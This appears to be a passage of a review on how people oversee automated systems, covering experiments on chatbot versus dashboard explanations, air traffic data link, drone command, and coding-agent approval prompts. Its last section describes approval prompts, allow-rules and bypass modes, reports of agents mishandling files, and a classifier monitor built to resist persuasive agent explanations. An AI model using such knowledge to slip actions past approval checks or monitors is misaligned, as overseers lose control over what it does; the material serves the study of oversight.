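He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) used these measures in an experiment with 306 people, reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* "XAI" stands for explainable AI, the field of showing people why a system made a prediction. The researchers recruited participants through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and each participant judged ten loan applications. For each application, they saw eleven facts about the applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw an automated system's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers chose seven cases that the system got right and three that it got wrong. The system was highly confident in two of its three mistakes. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice got about 60% right.

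All five groups saw the system's prediction, and one group saw nothing more. The other four could also look at five kinds of explanation, including the facts that weighed most in the prediction, the smallest change to the application that would reverse it, and the prediction for an application that the participant had altered. The dashboard group switched between the explanations with tabs. Another group got them from a scripted chatbot with buttons and menus. A third used a version of that chatbot that also compared the system's reasons with the three facts the participant had given as reasons for their first decision. The last group could type any question to a chatbot, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, that selected explanations and described them in prose.

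| Group | Average minutes | Accuracy | Agreement | Appropriate reliance on the system | Appropriate self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 22 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 34 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scripted chat | 52 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Scripted chat with the participant's own reasons | 45 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Language-model chat | 62 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

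Explanations made people agree with the system more often, whichever interface they used, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People who saw explanations were also much more likely to give up a correct answer of their own. Self-reliance was 0.57 in the group that saw only the prediction and significantly lower in each of the other four groups.

He and colleagues then compared the groups in pairs and found significantly lower self-reliance with the language-model chat (0.11) than with the dashboard (0.29). Neither scripted chatbot differed significantly from the dashboard. Over-reliance therefore rose with free conversation with a language model, but there is no good evidence that the question-and-answer format alone increased it. The scripted chatbot had one apparent advantage over the prediction alone, in appropriate reliance on the system (0.60 against 0.35).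 The overall test for that measure was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but not at the stricter 0.0125 that the researchers had adopted because they were testing four hypotheses.

The published averages also make it possible to work out how often people followed right and wrong advice. Every participant saw the same ten cases, and each decision had only two possible answers, so a person who disagreed with wrong advice was right. If 30% of the advice is wrong, then:

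share of decisions that follow wrong advice = (agreement − accuracy + 0.30) ÷ 2

For the language-model chat, this gives (0.89 − 0.63 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.28. Wrong advice made up 0.30 of the cases, so people followed about 93% of it. The same calculation gives 85% for the dashboard and 70% for the prediction alone. People followed 87% of right advice with the chat, 86% with the dashboard and 76% with the prediction alone. These figures could be off by a point or two because the published averages are rounded. Accuracy hardly moved because explanations led people to accept more bad advice as well as more good advice. With the language model, people followed wrong advice at least as readily as right advice.

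The self-reliance scores rest on at most three decisions per participant, because the system was wrong on only three loans. A participant who was initially right on just one of those loans could score only 0 or 1, and the scores within each group vary widely. He and colleagues also added the language-model group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. Its 61 participants may have differed from the earlier ones in ways unrelated to the chatbot.

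The results for understanding and trust are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the abstract, He and colleagues write that chat led to a better understanding of the system and higher trust than the dashboard. But in their tests, participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots. On one trust scale, people with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot rated the system as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the prediction did, but the ratings did not differ significantly between dashboard and chat. The interfaces had no significant effect on the other two trust scales, which covered the system's reliability and trust in general.

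The researchers also measured understanding objectively by comparing the three facts that each participant named as most important with the facts that had weighed most in the system's prediction. The language-model group did significantly worse on this measure than the dashboard group and both scripted-chat groups, although it had spent the longest on the task.

Suppose the refund overseer rightly doubts all 16 of the wrong decisions that the detector flags in an hour, then looks at the system's reasons. Going by the self-reliance scores, an overseer who behaved like the dashboard group would stand by their judgement in about five cases, and one who behaved like the language-model group in about two. The real losses may be smaller, because a refund clerk probably knows more about refunds than an online volunteer knows about loans. But participants in the experiment had to commit to an answer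 before they saw the advice, and the shop has no such safeguard.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations produced an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works better than one really does. On this account, participants came to feel that they understood the system because they could ask why it had made a prediction and always got an answer. They therefore overestimated what it could do and accepted its advice without considering whether its reasons were good. A language model would strengthen the effect because it turns charts and numbers into coherent, plausible prose that fits the question.

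This can happen even if every explanation is true, because the explanations describe how the system reached its prediction, and the reasons for a wrong prediction can be easy to describe. At the shop, the overseer might ask why the system refused a refund and learn that the courier had recorded a delivery. The answer is accurate, but the refusal is still wrong if the courier left the parcel in a shared hallway and a neighbour took it. Having got a reason, the overseer might stop there. If they had seen the delivery scan in a table, they might also have noticed that the signature column was empty.

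Some of the data fit the illusion account. Participants who rated the explanations as more useful agreed with the system more often (correlation 0.36) and kept fewer of their own correct answers (correlation −0.30). The language-model group also had the lowest objective understanding and the greatest over-reliance.

Other results fit the illusion explanation poorly. Objective understanding had almost the same negative correlation with self-reliance (−0.30) as the perceived usefulness of the explanations did, so people who knew which facts the system used also gave up their own correct answers more often. This may be partly because participants scored higher on understanding when they named the same reasons as the system, and people who adopt its reasons are likely to adopt its conclusions. The language-model group also did not trust the system more than the dashboard group did, and its average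 trust scores were slightly lower. The researchers did not measure the illusion directly, which would have required comparing what participants thought they understood with what they could explain.

Several simpler explanations are possible for the language-model group. Its members sent 1,946 messages, about 32 each, and the researchers sorted the valid ones into requests for explanations, greetings, and requests for an opinion, such as whether the chatbot thought the applicant was creditworthy. If the chatbot answered a request for an opinion by repeating the prediction, the participant may have counted the same advice twice. The group also looked at the charts showing how a fact affects the system's predictions in general only 3.6 times on average, compared with 13.5 for the scripted-chat group. Most of their questions were about the prediction in front of them, so they may have learned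 little about where the system tends to go wrong.

Fatigue is another possible explanation. The researchers paid everyone £4 for an estimated 30 minutes, plus five pence for each correct decision, but the language-model group took 62 minutes on average. People who have spent twice the expected time on a task may accept advice just to finish. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. A study could address fatigue with a design like that of *Conversational Explanations* (2025), which compares people who discuss an explanation with a chatbot against a control group that spends 15 minutes studying the explanation alone.

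One variant of the scripted chatbot brought up the participant's own reasons to counter over-reliance. He et al. expected it to make people reconsider the advice more critically, but it did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chat. Prompting people to compare reasons seems to be a weaker intervention than forcing them to pause before they accept advice, as other prototypes do.

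### Twenty drone alerts

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, report a similar result in a setting closer to oversight. Their system uses network traffic and flight data to detect attacks on an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone. They divided 57 people with some experience of AI evenly into three groups. One group saw only the system's verdict on each alert, another could also consult a dashboard, and the third could question a chatbot built on Meta's language model Llama 3.1. Everyone audited the same 20 alerts, and the system was right on 14 and wrong on six.

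| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Appropriate self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both interfaces were associated with better decisions, and chat was associated with the greatest over-reliance. Participants rated the chatbot's explanations as slightly more useful than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90), but trusted the system almost equally with either interface (4.23 against 4.20).

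Nguyen and colleagues conclude that chat reduced self-reliance compared with the dashboard, but they did not test that difference by itself. They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which detects only whether at least one group differs from another. The large gap between the verdict-only group and the other two could have produced the significant result alone. With 19 people in each group and the reported spread, the gap between 0.29 and 0.11 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

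A more serious problem is that the figures are almost identical to those from the loan experiment. For each of five measures of behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues report an average and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) for three groups, along with one test statistic, which makes 35 numbers. To two decimal places, 33 of these match the numbers that He and colleagues published for their prediction-only, dashboard and language-model groups. The other two are average accuracies, which are 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with chat in the drone study, but 0.65 and 0.63 in the loan experiment. The test statistic for accuracy is 9.09 in both papers, although two of the averages it compares are different.

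The statistics also fit the loan experiment better. Both papers report a test statistic of 38.26 for self-reliance, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives about 10 for the drone study's 57 people in three groups and about 38 for the loan experiment's 306 people in five groups. The drone paper does not cite the loan experiment, and neither paper explains the match. Unless it is explained, the drone figures should not count as independent evidence. The measured difference in self-reliance between dashboards and language-model chat therefore depends on the loan experiment, which had 61 people in each group and three wrong predictions.

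### Questions about a factory

In the loan experiment, the chatbot explained advice that came from a separate system. An overseer can also use chat to look things up, as when the refund overseer asks whether two accounts share a phone number. Figliè and colleagues studied this kind of use with 20 people, 18 of whom had a background in computer science, and data from a simulated factory. Each participant did two tasks with a commercial dashboard from Zerynth and two with a chatbot that the researchers had built on GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. In two of the tasks, participants had to find a fact. In the other two, they had to weigh several figures, in one to find the cutting machine on which an automatic power-down would save the most money, and in the other to choose the best sequence of machines for an urgent order.

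Ten people did each task with each interface:

| Task | Time with chat compared with the dashboard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First fact | 41% shorter | No difference |
| Second fact | 8% longer, not significant | Higher with chat, not significant |
| Power-down | 46% shorter | Significantly higher with chat |
| Urgent order | 30% longer, not significant | No significant difference |

Participants were significantly faster with chat in two tasks and significantly more accurate in one. None of these three results would remain significant after correcting for the four tasks tested, so they are at best suggestive. The power-down task, where chat did better on both speed and accuracy, required participants to compare a cost across machines, and the chatbot could do the calculations for them.

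Participants found chat more useful but were reluctant to depend on it. Asked which interface they would choose if speed mattered, 15 named the chatbot and three the dashboard. Asked the same about situations where confidence mattered, 18 chose the dashboard, two said both, and nobody chose the chatbot alone. However, participants split evenly on how confident they felt in each interface, with eight on each side. They may have been comfortable using the chatbot but still wanted to see the data before making a decision they would have to defend.

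The interviews support this reading. One participant said that seeing the raw data in a dashboard "makes me more confident of the data being returned". Others repeated a question to the chatbot to see whether the answer changed, and one who challenged its answers lost confidence when they did. Another wanted to know how the system retrieved its information before believing it. Figliè and colleagues point out that such checking can use up part of the time a quick answer saves. Repeating a question is also a poor check, since a system can make the same mistake twice. Even so, several participants finished tasks using answers they doubted.

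Using the dashboard, one participant zoomed in on a machine and could not find the way back, and another had to keep reopening and sorting views to compare machines. People who lacked confidence with the dashboard tended to blame their own inexperience, but with the chatbot they blamed the system. One participant preferred the dashboard for working out what to ask and the chatbot for asking a specific question.

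The researchers had a stake in both interfaces. They built the chatbot, and one of them holds a senior post at Zerynth, which provided the dashboard and computing resources. They used three language models and a human researcher to classify what participants said, and agreement among the four was only moderate.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger experiment by the group, with 134 people who make decisions in industry. Each person used either a dashboard or a language-model chatbot for three tasks of increasing complexity. Chat reduced reported mental workload and made people faster in the easier work, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither interface was consistently more accurate. The researchers expected skill with data to change the results, but found no reliable effect. Participants again did not prefer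 chat as the only basis for later decisions, though the researchers measured what people said they would rely on, not what they did. In the loan experiment, where the researchers observed behaviour, people relied heavily on the chatbot.

Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, found the same mixture of preferences among five people with healthcare backgrounds who examined a system's predictions of heart disease. The participants found the chatbot easier to start using and liked that it discussed one patient at a time. The dashboard let them see information about that patient and the whole model together. The researchers interviewed three of the participants, and all three wanted one tool that combined the two. Five people are too few to show that either version led to better decisions.

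The design of Barbu and colleagues' chatbot could reduce some of the risks of the others. The language model only interprets the question and chooses which analysis to run. It never receives the results, which the software displays in fixed templates beside a list of the analyses it ran. They chose this design partly to keep patient data away from outside companies, but it also prevents the language model from misreporting a figure. The model can still choose the wrong analysis, but the user can see which one it chose. With this design, a refund overseer who asked about a customer's deliveries would see the courier's records instead of a paragraph about them.

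### Evidence that points the other way

The loan experiment suggests that persuasive prose makes people accept more advice, right or wrong. A later experiment, in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), only partly supports this. Participants followed a system's predictions significantly more often when they saw a neutral written explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but the effect tapered off as the text became more persuasive. The researchers suspect that people did not find the most extreme versions convincing. If so, a chatbot with a measured tone could be more likely to mislead an overseer than one that pushes its conclusion hard.

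*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people accepted right advice and overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from cases where the advice was right, which people followed 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The loan experiment found a much larger loss of self-reliance. The two experiments may differ because of the task or the interface, since a short text beside the advice is less engaging than a conversation about it. The researchers warn that their result does not show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

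*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) provides better evidence that chat can help people detect errors. The researchers added citations to a chatbot's claims about a dataset, and readers could open a small window showing the steps and results behind each claim. In one online experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they tended to rate wrong claims as less accurate with citations than with either no explanation or the program code behind the claim. Participants gave ratings and did not make decisions, but the results suggest that over-reliance on chat depends partly on how much work it takes to reach the evidence. At the shop, a sentence about nine missing parcels could link to the nine delivery records.

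Lomo and Singh (2025) still expect conversation itself to help. In *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, they plan to compare dialogue with static charts in a task where people try to detect deception. They predict that dialogue will make people better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. He et al. had predicted much the same for their loan experiment.

### From the laboratory to a running system

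The time participants took limits how far the results apply to the refund system. In the loan experiment, the dashboard group spent on average 12 minutes longer than the group with only the prediction, or a little over a minute per loan. The language-model group spent 40 minutes longer, or four minutes per loan. The refund system makes 36 decisions in the extra time the dashboard took and 120 in the extra time the language model took, so its overseer would have to review far faster. The researchers required chat users to view at least two explanations in each conversation, which added time, so a practised overseer with an optional chat panel would be quicker. But a quicker overseer would also check less, and the experiment does not show how much over-reliance would increase as a result.

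Time pressure may well change how the interfaces compare. Figliè and colleagues cite Spatola (2024), who found that people relied more on chatbots that gave direct answers, particularly under time pressure. If that holds for oversight, the laboratory results understate the risk of chat in a fast system. Dashboard users under time pressure might also miss a column they would otherwise have read. By design, both factory experiments used data that did not change while participants worked, so they did not test these effects.

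The system in the experiments was also wrong more often, on 30% of the loans and drone alerts, compared with 1% of the shop's refunds, or 15% of the refunds that a good detector passes to the overseer. Where nearly all the advice is right, people have more reason to accept it and fewer chances to learn what a mistake looks like, so over-reliance could be more common. Each instance would do less harm, however, since the advice is usually right. The researchers also gave participants the doubtful cases one by one, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well people notice such cases themselves. Cummings and Mitchell found noticing to be the main source of delay when people supervised several aircraft.

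Most participants were not specialists in what they were judging. Online volunteers assessed loans for a few pence per correct answer, and students chose machines for a fictional factory. The 134 industrial decision-makers are the main exception, but the researchers measured only their intended reliance, not their actual reliance. Someone who has handled refunds for ten years may spot a weak reason more quickly, and someone who must answer to customers for mistakes may look harder for one. Expertise could also make a conversation more efficient, because an expert knows which question to ask.

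In all these studies, participants' decisions affected only the case in front of them. Someone who noticed that the loan system was wrong about applicants with a particular kind of credit history could reject its advice each time, but could not suspend that class of decision, change the rule, or halt the system. The experiments therefore measured how well people judge advice through each interface, but not how quickly and reliably they can use the interface to stop a system that keeps making the same mistake.

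## Simulator studies of free language and fixed messages under time pressure

Participants in the loan and factory experiments could take as long as they liked over each case. Pilots and drone operators can't, because new instructions and vehicle problems arrive before they have dealt with the previous ones. Air traffic controllers have long given instructions by radio, but in recent decades they have increasingly sent them as fixed text messages. Research on drones and robots has moved in the opposite direction, from maps and menus towards orders in ordinary sentences.

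In air traffic control, people make the decisions. A controller decides that an aircraft should climb, and a pilot checks the instruction and carries it out. The evidence can therefore show only how the medium affects the length of an exchange, how often people mishear or overlook a message, and where they have to look. It cannot show whether a person would rely too much on an automated system. The comparison between radio and fixed messages is also narrower than one between a chatbot and a dashboard, since controllers on the radio mostly use standard phrases. But either side can depart from those phrases at any moment to ask for a repeat or explain a problem.

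### How an exchange runs

The controller says the aircraft's call sign and the instruction over a radio frequency shared by all the aircraft in that block of airspace. The pilot repeats the instruction in a readback, and the controller listens for mistakes. Only one person can speak on the frequency at a time.

Controller–pilot data link communications (CPDLC, or data link) replaces speech with text messages from a fixed set. *Re-examination of Mixed Media Communication* (Dunbar, McGann and colleagues, 2001) describes the sequence on a Boeing 747-400. A chime sounds and the words "ATC Message" (air traffic control) appear. A pilot presses a key to open the message on the flight computer's screen, reads it, selects accept, reject or standby, and presses a second button to confirm. Other aircraft label the answers WILCO ("will comply"), UNABLE and STANDBY. On many aircraft, a LOAD button copies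 a new route into the flight computer so pilots don't have to retype it.

L3Harris, the contractor behind the American system, reminds crews in its *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026) that after replying STANDBY they must still accept or refuse.

An overseer approving refunds is in the pilot's position, because an approval prompt resembles an incoming message. An overseer who tells the refund system to stop paying a customer is in the controller's position. A fixed format has different advantages and disadvantages for each.

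### Seconds per message

Dunbar and colleagues put five crews of two airline pilots in a full 747-400 simulator at NASA. Each crew flew six legs of 20 to 30 minutes, two with voice, two with data link and two with a mixture. Each test message contained two commands, and the messages came in pairs. The second message arrived either five seconds or a minute after the crew opened the first or read it back.

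A spoken exchange took 12.9 seconds on average, from the start of the message to the end of the readback, with no significant difference between messages a minute apart and messages five seconds apart. With data link alone, an exchange took 24.5 seconds at the one-minute spacing and 38 seconds at the five-second spacing.

Part of the extra time is waiting, because the second message appeared while the crew was still dealing with the first. But the interruption also made the first message take longer, 39 seconds instead of 26 across all the flights that used data link. The queueing formula does not account for this slowdown, so a manager who measured review times in a quiet hour would underestimate the delays in a busy one.

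The slower exchange can still raise the number of aircraft that a controller handles, because it leaves the frequency free and the controller can send another message while the first crew is reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimates in *NAC Data Comm* (2024) that data link between airports had saved more than 7.2 million minutes of radio time since 2019 over about 9.1 million flights, or about 48 seconds a flight.

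Routine messages give the clearest savings. FlightGlobal reported that the control centre at Maastricht, in the Netherlands, had automated an instruction to change an aircraft's code, which up to 400 aircraft a day needed. The centre expected this to save controllers six seconds an aircraft, or 40 minutes a day. Controllers could override the system at any time.

Aviation Today's *Link 2000 CPDLC System Steams Ahead* (2004) cited simulations in which a block of airspace could take 11% more aircraft if three quarters of them had data link. SITA's *How VDL can sustain Baseline 2 services, and soon* claims that controllers would have to cut capacity by 20% to 35% if data link were unavailable over Germany or France in the busiest months. SITA provides the network, so it has an interest in a high figure. The first figure also measures the gain from adding data link, while the second measures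 the loss from removing it, which may be larger once controllers have come to depend on it.

### Mishearing, and where pilots look

In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on the runway at Tenerife after one captain took off without clearance. The collision killed 583 people and remains the worst accident in aviation. Helleberg and Wickens (2003), in *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance*, cite radio miscommunication as a significant cause among many. They tested whether text would prevent such errors and how much it would interfere with the pilot's other work.

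Fifteen flight instructors flew alone in a simulator of a small single-engine aircraft. Each instruction they received contained two to six items, such as a heading, an altitude and a radio frequency, and came by synthesised voice, as text on a screen, or both. The pilots read each instruction back aloud, followed it, and called out whenever they saw another aircraft. On flights with voice they could take notes on a clipboard, except on a final flight, which tested how much they could remember without notes.

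| How instructions arrived | Share of the content read back wrongly | Average time to spot another aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, with notes | 10% | 38 seconds |
| Text | 3% | 30 seconds |
| Voice and text together | 4% | 34 seconds |
| Voice, from memory | 20% | 36 seconds |

Text was best on both measures, and pilots also held their course and altitude most accurately with it. The clipboard kept pilots' eyes inside the cockpit more than the text screen did, though many people had worried about the screen. Pilots spent about 14% of their time looking at their notes with voice, and 11% looking at the text screen when they had one. Each look at the clipboard lasted 2.1 seconds, compared with 1.3 for the screen. Pilots looked outside 19% of the time with voice and 22% with text.

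Giving pilots voice as well as text didn't help, although they could have listened while looking out of the window. Helleberg and Wickens suggest this is because sudden sounds tend to pull attention away from a continuing visual task, even when that task matters more. They cite a review by Dismukes (2001) of 107 reported incidents in which an interruption had distracted a crew, 68 of which involved communication as the interruption. A chat assistant that speaks or chimes at each new refund would interrupt the overseer in the same way, while a new row at the bottom of a table would not.

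Airline crews differ from a lone instructor because one pilot can handle messages while the other flies. The crews in the NASA simulator made no readback errors, but they heard only about 120 spoken test messages, so by the rule of three the true error rate could be as high as 2.5%. They found the time spent looking down at data link only moderately acceptable, rating it 3.5 out of 5. The FAA claims that data link between airports has prevented more than 1.8 million readback errors since 2019, or about one for every five flights, but this must be an estimate because prevented errors can't be counted.

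Text also lets people recheck messages. Crews in the NASA study went back to the message log 41 times, and on flights with data link alone they never asked the controller for clarification. The log would also help someone reconstruct the exchange later.

### Mistakes that fixed messages introduce

Fixed wording prevents mishearing, but pilots can still misread it. *Recommended Practices for CPDLC in Europe* (2026), from the European air traffic management organisation EUROCONTROL, warns about messages that begin "CLEARED TO" and name a waypoint, followed by "VIA" and several other waypoints. These messages change the route, but pilots can mistake them for permission to fly straight to the first waypoint named. The system has a separate message for that.

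L3Harris describes a more worrying misunderstanding, in which some pilots took a missing reply for approval and changed course without a clearance. When a pilot's request goes unanswered for seven and a half minutes, some Airbus aircraft alternate the words "REMINDER" and "NO ATC REPLY" on the screen, and the pilots misread this as approval. According to the newsletter, a real clearance always offers WILCO, STANDBY or UNABLE as replies. A refund dashboard could cause the same confusion with a label such as "no objection received", which doesn't show whether a colleague has looked at the case.

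Automatic data transfer can also fail without warning. When a message changes the arrival route, the LOAD button may not load that part, and the pilot has to enter it by hand. Some flight computers also pick the wrong waypoint when two have the same name. L3Harris therefore asks crews to check the loaded route against the message. For the same reason, someone confirming a pre-filled form to block a customer would need to check the account number.

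Finally, a person might not answer. According to L3Harris, failures to respond to certain messages make up about 25% of data link issues and force controllers back to the radio, which increases everyone's workload. On the radio, a controller notices within seconds when nobody replies.

### What other pilots overhear

On a shared frequency, pilots hear the instructions that controllers give to other aircraft. A crew that hears several aircraft ahead ask to fly around a storm can prepare to do the same, and one that hears another aircraft cleared onto its runway can object. A data link message goes only to the aircraft it concerns, so crews lose this information as more communication moves to text. The information is most useful near airports, where aircraft are close together and pilots have the least time to ask. But most of the talk on a busy frequency concerns other aircraft and can distract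 a crew from its own work.

*Effects of the Controller-to-Pilot Data Link (Datalink) on Crew Communication*, on a simulator study for the FAA, found that data link also changes how the two pilots talk to each other. With radio, both hear an instruction through their headsets at the same moment, whereas with data link they have to communicate in new ways to make sure that both know about it. Dunbar and colleagues dealt with this by asking both pilots to read every message from the display themselves, which takes a second person's time.

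With data link, pilots lose a shared channel on which they can overhear each other. Two refund clerks who each talk to a chatbot in a private window would not overhear each other's work either, even though they are using language. A dashboard that shows every overseer's recent actions could restore some of what a shared channel provides.

### Why urgent messages stay on the radio

EUROCONTROL lists several reasons why controllers still speak to aircraft that have data link. One is that the situation may be time-critical, as with instructions about how fast to climb or descend. Others are messages lost on a slow network, technical limits on the ground, and the wish to give a climbing aircraft its next altitude before it has to level off. If an Airbus shows a message more than two minutes old, its pilots must confirm it by voice before acting on it. L3Harris similarly advises pilots who want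 to fly around bad weather to ask by voice if time is critical, and to use voice again for any further change once they have left the route.

The NASA study supports this division. Some of its messages amended the previous instruction by stopping a climb or hurrying a turn. Crews answered these messages equally quickly at both spacings when all communication was by voice, but when it was all by data link, a five-second gap greatly slowed their response to the urgent message.

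But the radio was less dependable when crews were also using data link. Crews never answered four spoken messages, all on mixed flights, which included 40 spoken test messages. Three of the four came within seconds after a data link message. In one case the pilots agreed to deal with the spoken message once they had finished the written one, and then forgot. Crews left out part of an instruction seven times, six of them on mixed flights. In an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, pilots tended to close a data link message before turning to the spoken one, and by then they had trouble remembering it.

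This problem could also arise in hybrid interfaces, where an overseer might be halfway through a form when a colleague or a chat assistant raises something urgent. The study involved only ten pilots, who received messages in pairs. The five-second gap is close to the pace of a burst of flagged refunds, and the one-minute gap is longer than the shop's average of 34 seconds between flags. Both gaps are much longer than the time between the refund system's own decisions, and no crew had to keep up the faster pace for an hour.

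### Where data link is in use

Aviation has settled on using both voice radio and data link. EUROCONTROL says that logging on to data link is mandatory in most European airspace in 2026, and that disconnecting on purpose is equivalent to switching off the radio. Its *Network Status* places the requirement above flight level 285 (about 28,500 feet), with some exemptions. SITA's *Summer 2025* reports that around 60% of commercial flights in Europe use data link.

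The United States is further behind. In December 2024, data link was available at 65 airports, mainly for clearances before departure, and around the clock at 17 of the centres that control aircraft between airports. That October, 41% of airline flights in that airspace used it. The NextGen Advisory Committee's *En Route Data Communications* (2024), a joint assessment by the FAA and industry, estimated that a new route sent by data link shortened the flight by 0.8 to 1.4 nautical miles, saving about ten seconds. Airlines told the committee they valued the system when it worked, but that it could be time-consuming and had technical problems. The committee expected the full set of messages to be available everywhere by the end of 2027. In June 2026, L3Harris reported that controllers at the New York and Washington centres had temporarily stopped sending instructions by data link while awaiting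 a fix.

The FAA has no plans to provide fixed-format data link messages at the facilities that guide aircraft approaching an airport, where instructions are frequent and urgent.

### Commanding several drones or robots

The operator of a team of drones usually works with a map, clicking on places to inspect or drawing routes between them. With a language model, the operator can instead type or say "inspect the north side of the warehouse and come back", and the model turns the sentence into a plan. Researchers have built several such systems, but they have mostly tested whether the plans work, and seldom whether one person can use the system to run a team under time pressure.

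*Chat with UAV* (2025) compares a language-model system with a conventional ground control station on 20 tasks, including inspecting a target, patrolling an area and planning several steps. Participants watched recorded clips of five tasks and chose the performance they preferred. A second group of 40 people compared language-model systems with each other and preferred the researchers' own to one without external tools. No participant had to compose an order while another drone waited, so their preferences are weak evidence of an operator's speed, errors or workload. The researchers acknowledge that sending each request to a language model adds a delay that direct manual control avoids.

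*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) mentions an earlier system that let operators talk to a whole team of drones, and notes that its developers ran no human studies. The paper instead uses a software agent that advises the operator on what to do next and can work with any interface.

Studies of maps and menus put people under more realistic pressure. In *HORUS* (2025), one operator guided two robots through a building to find a set of markers. Some participants steered the robots directly, while others could set destinations on a mixed-reality map and let the robots drive there. The map group finished significantly faster, and the difference between the average times was nearly twice the typical spread within a group. However, they needed 18 minutes of training instead of 7.

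Neither group in *HORUS* used language, but the result matters for studies that test it. Setting a destination saved time because the operator gave a goal and left the steering to the robot. Orders in ordinary language also give goals, so researchers who compared spoken commands with a joystick would credit language with a gain that clicking on a map can also provide. A fair test has to let both interfaces accept the same goals.

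In *FleetScape*, each drone inspected slightly less when the fleet grew from 5 to 10 drones, and the drop was larger from 10 to 15. The pilots' ratings of their own awareness and workload moved in opposite directions. The fleet's total output would fall between 10 and 15 drones only if each drone lost more than a third of its output. Pilots relied mainly on a three-dimensional model of the site, but at least one looked at a flat map instead when the model didn't make clear which way to turn a drone. A spoken description would be a poor substitute for either the model or the map in showing where something is.

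Language might work better when one order covers many vehicles. Sending every drone with a low battery back to base takes one sentence, but on a map without a battery filter the operator has to find and click on each drone. At the average speed Dhakal and colleagues measured, typing a 15-word order takes about 17 seconds, which is worthwhile for ten drones but probably not for one. None of these four studies tested that trade-off.

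### Which messages suit which format

Fixed messages work best for frequent instructions with a known form, such as a new frequency or altitude. They also work best for long instructions with several exact values, because the receiver doesn't have to remember them. At the shop, these would include blocking an account, setting a new refund limit and approving a single refund.

Free language suits situations that the designers did not foresee, or in which the two sides have understood different things. L3Harris tells crews to call the controller by voice whenever there is any discrepancy or confusion. It also says that, under upcoming changes, controllers will be able to send advisories in their own words, which pilots must acknowledge, but pilots should not send free text back because the system does not support it. A refund overseer who asks why two accounts share a phone number is in a similar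 position to a pilot querying an odd clearance, and needs an interface that accepts questions.

Speech is faster than fixed text in aviation, but in drone research a click on a map takes effect almost at once, while a sentence first has to go through a language model. Aviation's rule of using voice when time is short depends on a trained listener who understands the call and answers within seconds. An overseer who tells a chatbot to stop a faulty refund rule has no such listener. They have to write the instruction, wait for the model to interpret it, and check that it has stopped the right thing, while the refund system makes another decision every two seconds.

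## Approving actions one at a time: a controlled trial and usage records

A pilot answers each data link message from a controller with one of a few fixed replies. People who use AI coding agents answer approval prompts in much the same way, but dozens or hundreds of times a day, and the proposals come from a program. Their answers are therefore more direct evidence of how well people check an automated system one action at a time.

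### How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent reads, writes and runs software for a user, who describes the task in ordinary language. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original approval process of the company's agent, Claude Code. The agent can read and search files freely, but before it runs a command or changes a file, it pauses and shows the user the proposed action. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again about actions of that kind.

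That third answer creates an allow-rule, a standing permission that removes future prompts. Users can also write allow-rules in a settings file. A narrow rule might cover one tool that formats code. A rule for every Python program is far broader, because a Python program can delete files, send them to another computer or run any other command.

Users can also switch between modes during a session. Anthropic's documentation describes one mode that accepts file edits without asking and another in which the agent first draws up a plan. A bypass mode, which removes the prompts, appears only if the user starts the program with a special option. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of people who use coding agents, notes that other products require approval at different points. Codex, OpenAI's agent, works inside a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer) and asks for approval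 when it needs to go outside it.

Approval prompts also vary in what they show the user. For a file edit, the prompt usually shows the lines that the agent wants to remove and add. For a command, it often shows a single line of code, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this as the most common kind of prompt and the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, describes a short command that runs a set-up script. The command looks routine, but the script can contain anything, and the prompt doesn't show its contents. In 31 of the reports, users had approved something that the prompt did not let them understand. In 80, they had allowed the agent to act without asking.

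Anthropic's newer auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to allow something harmful. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about whatever it flagged. The software also ignores broad allow-rules, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the check.

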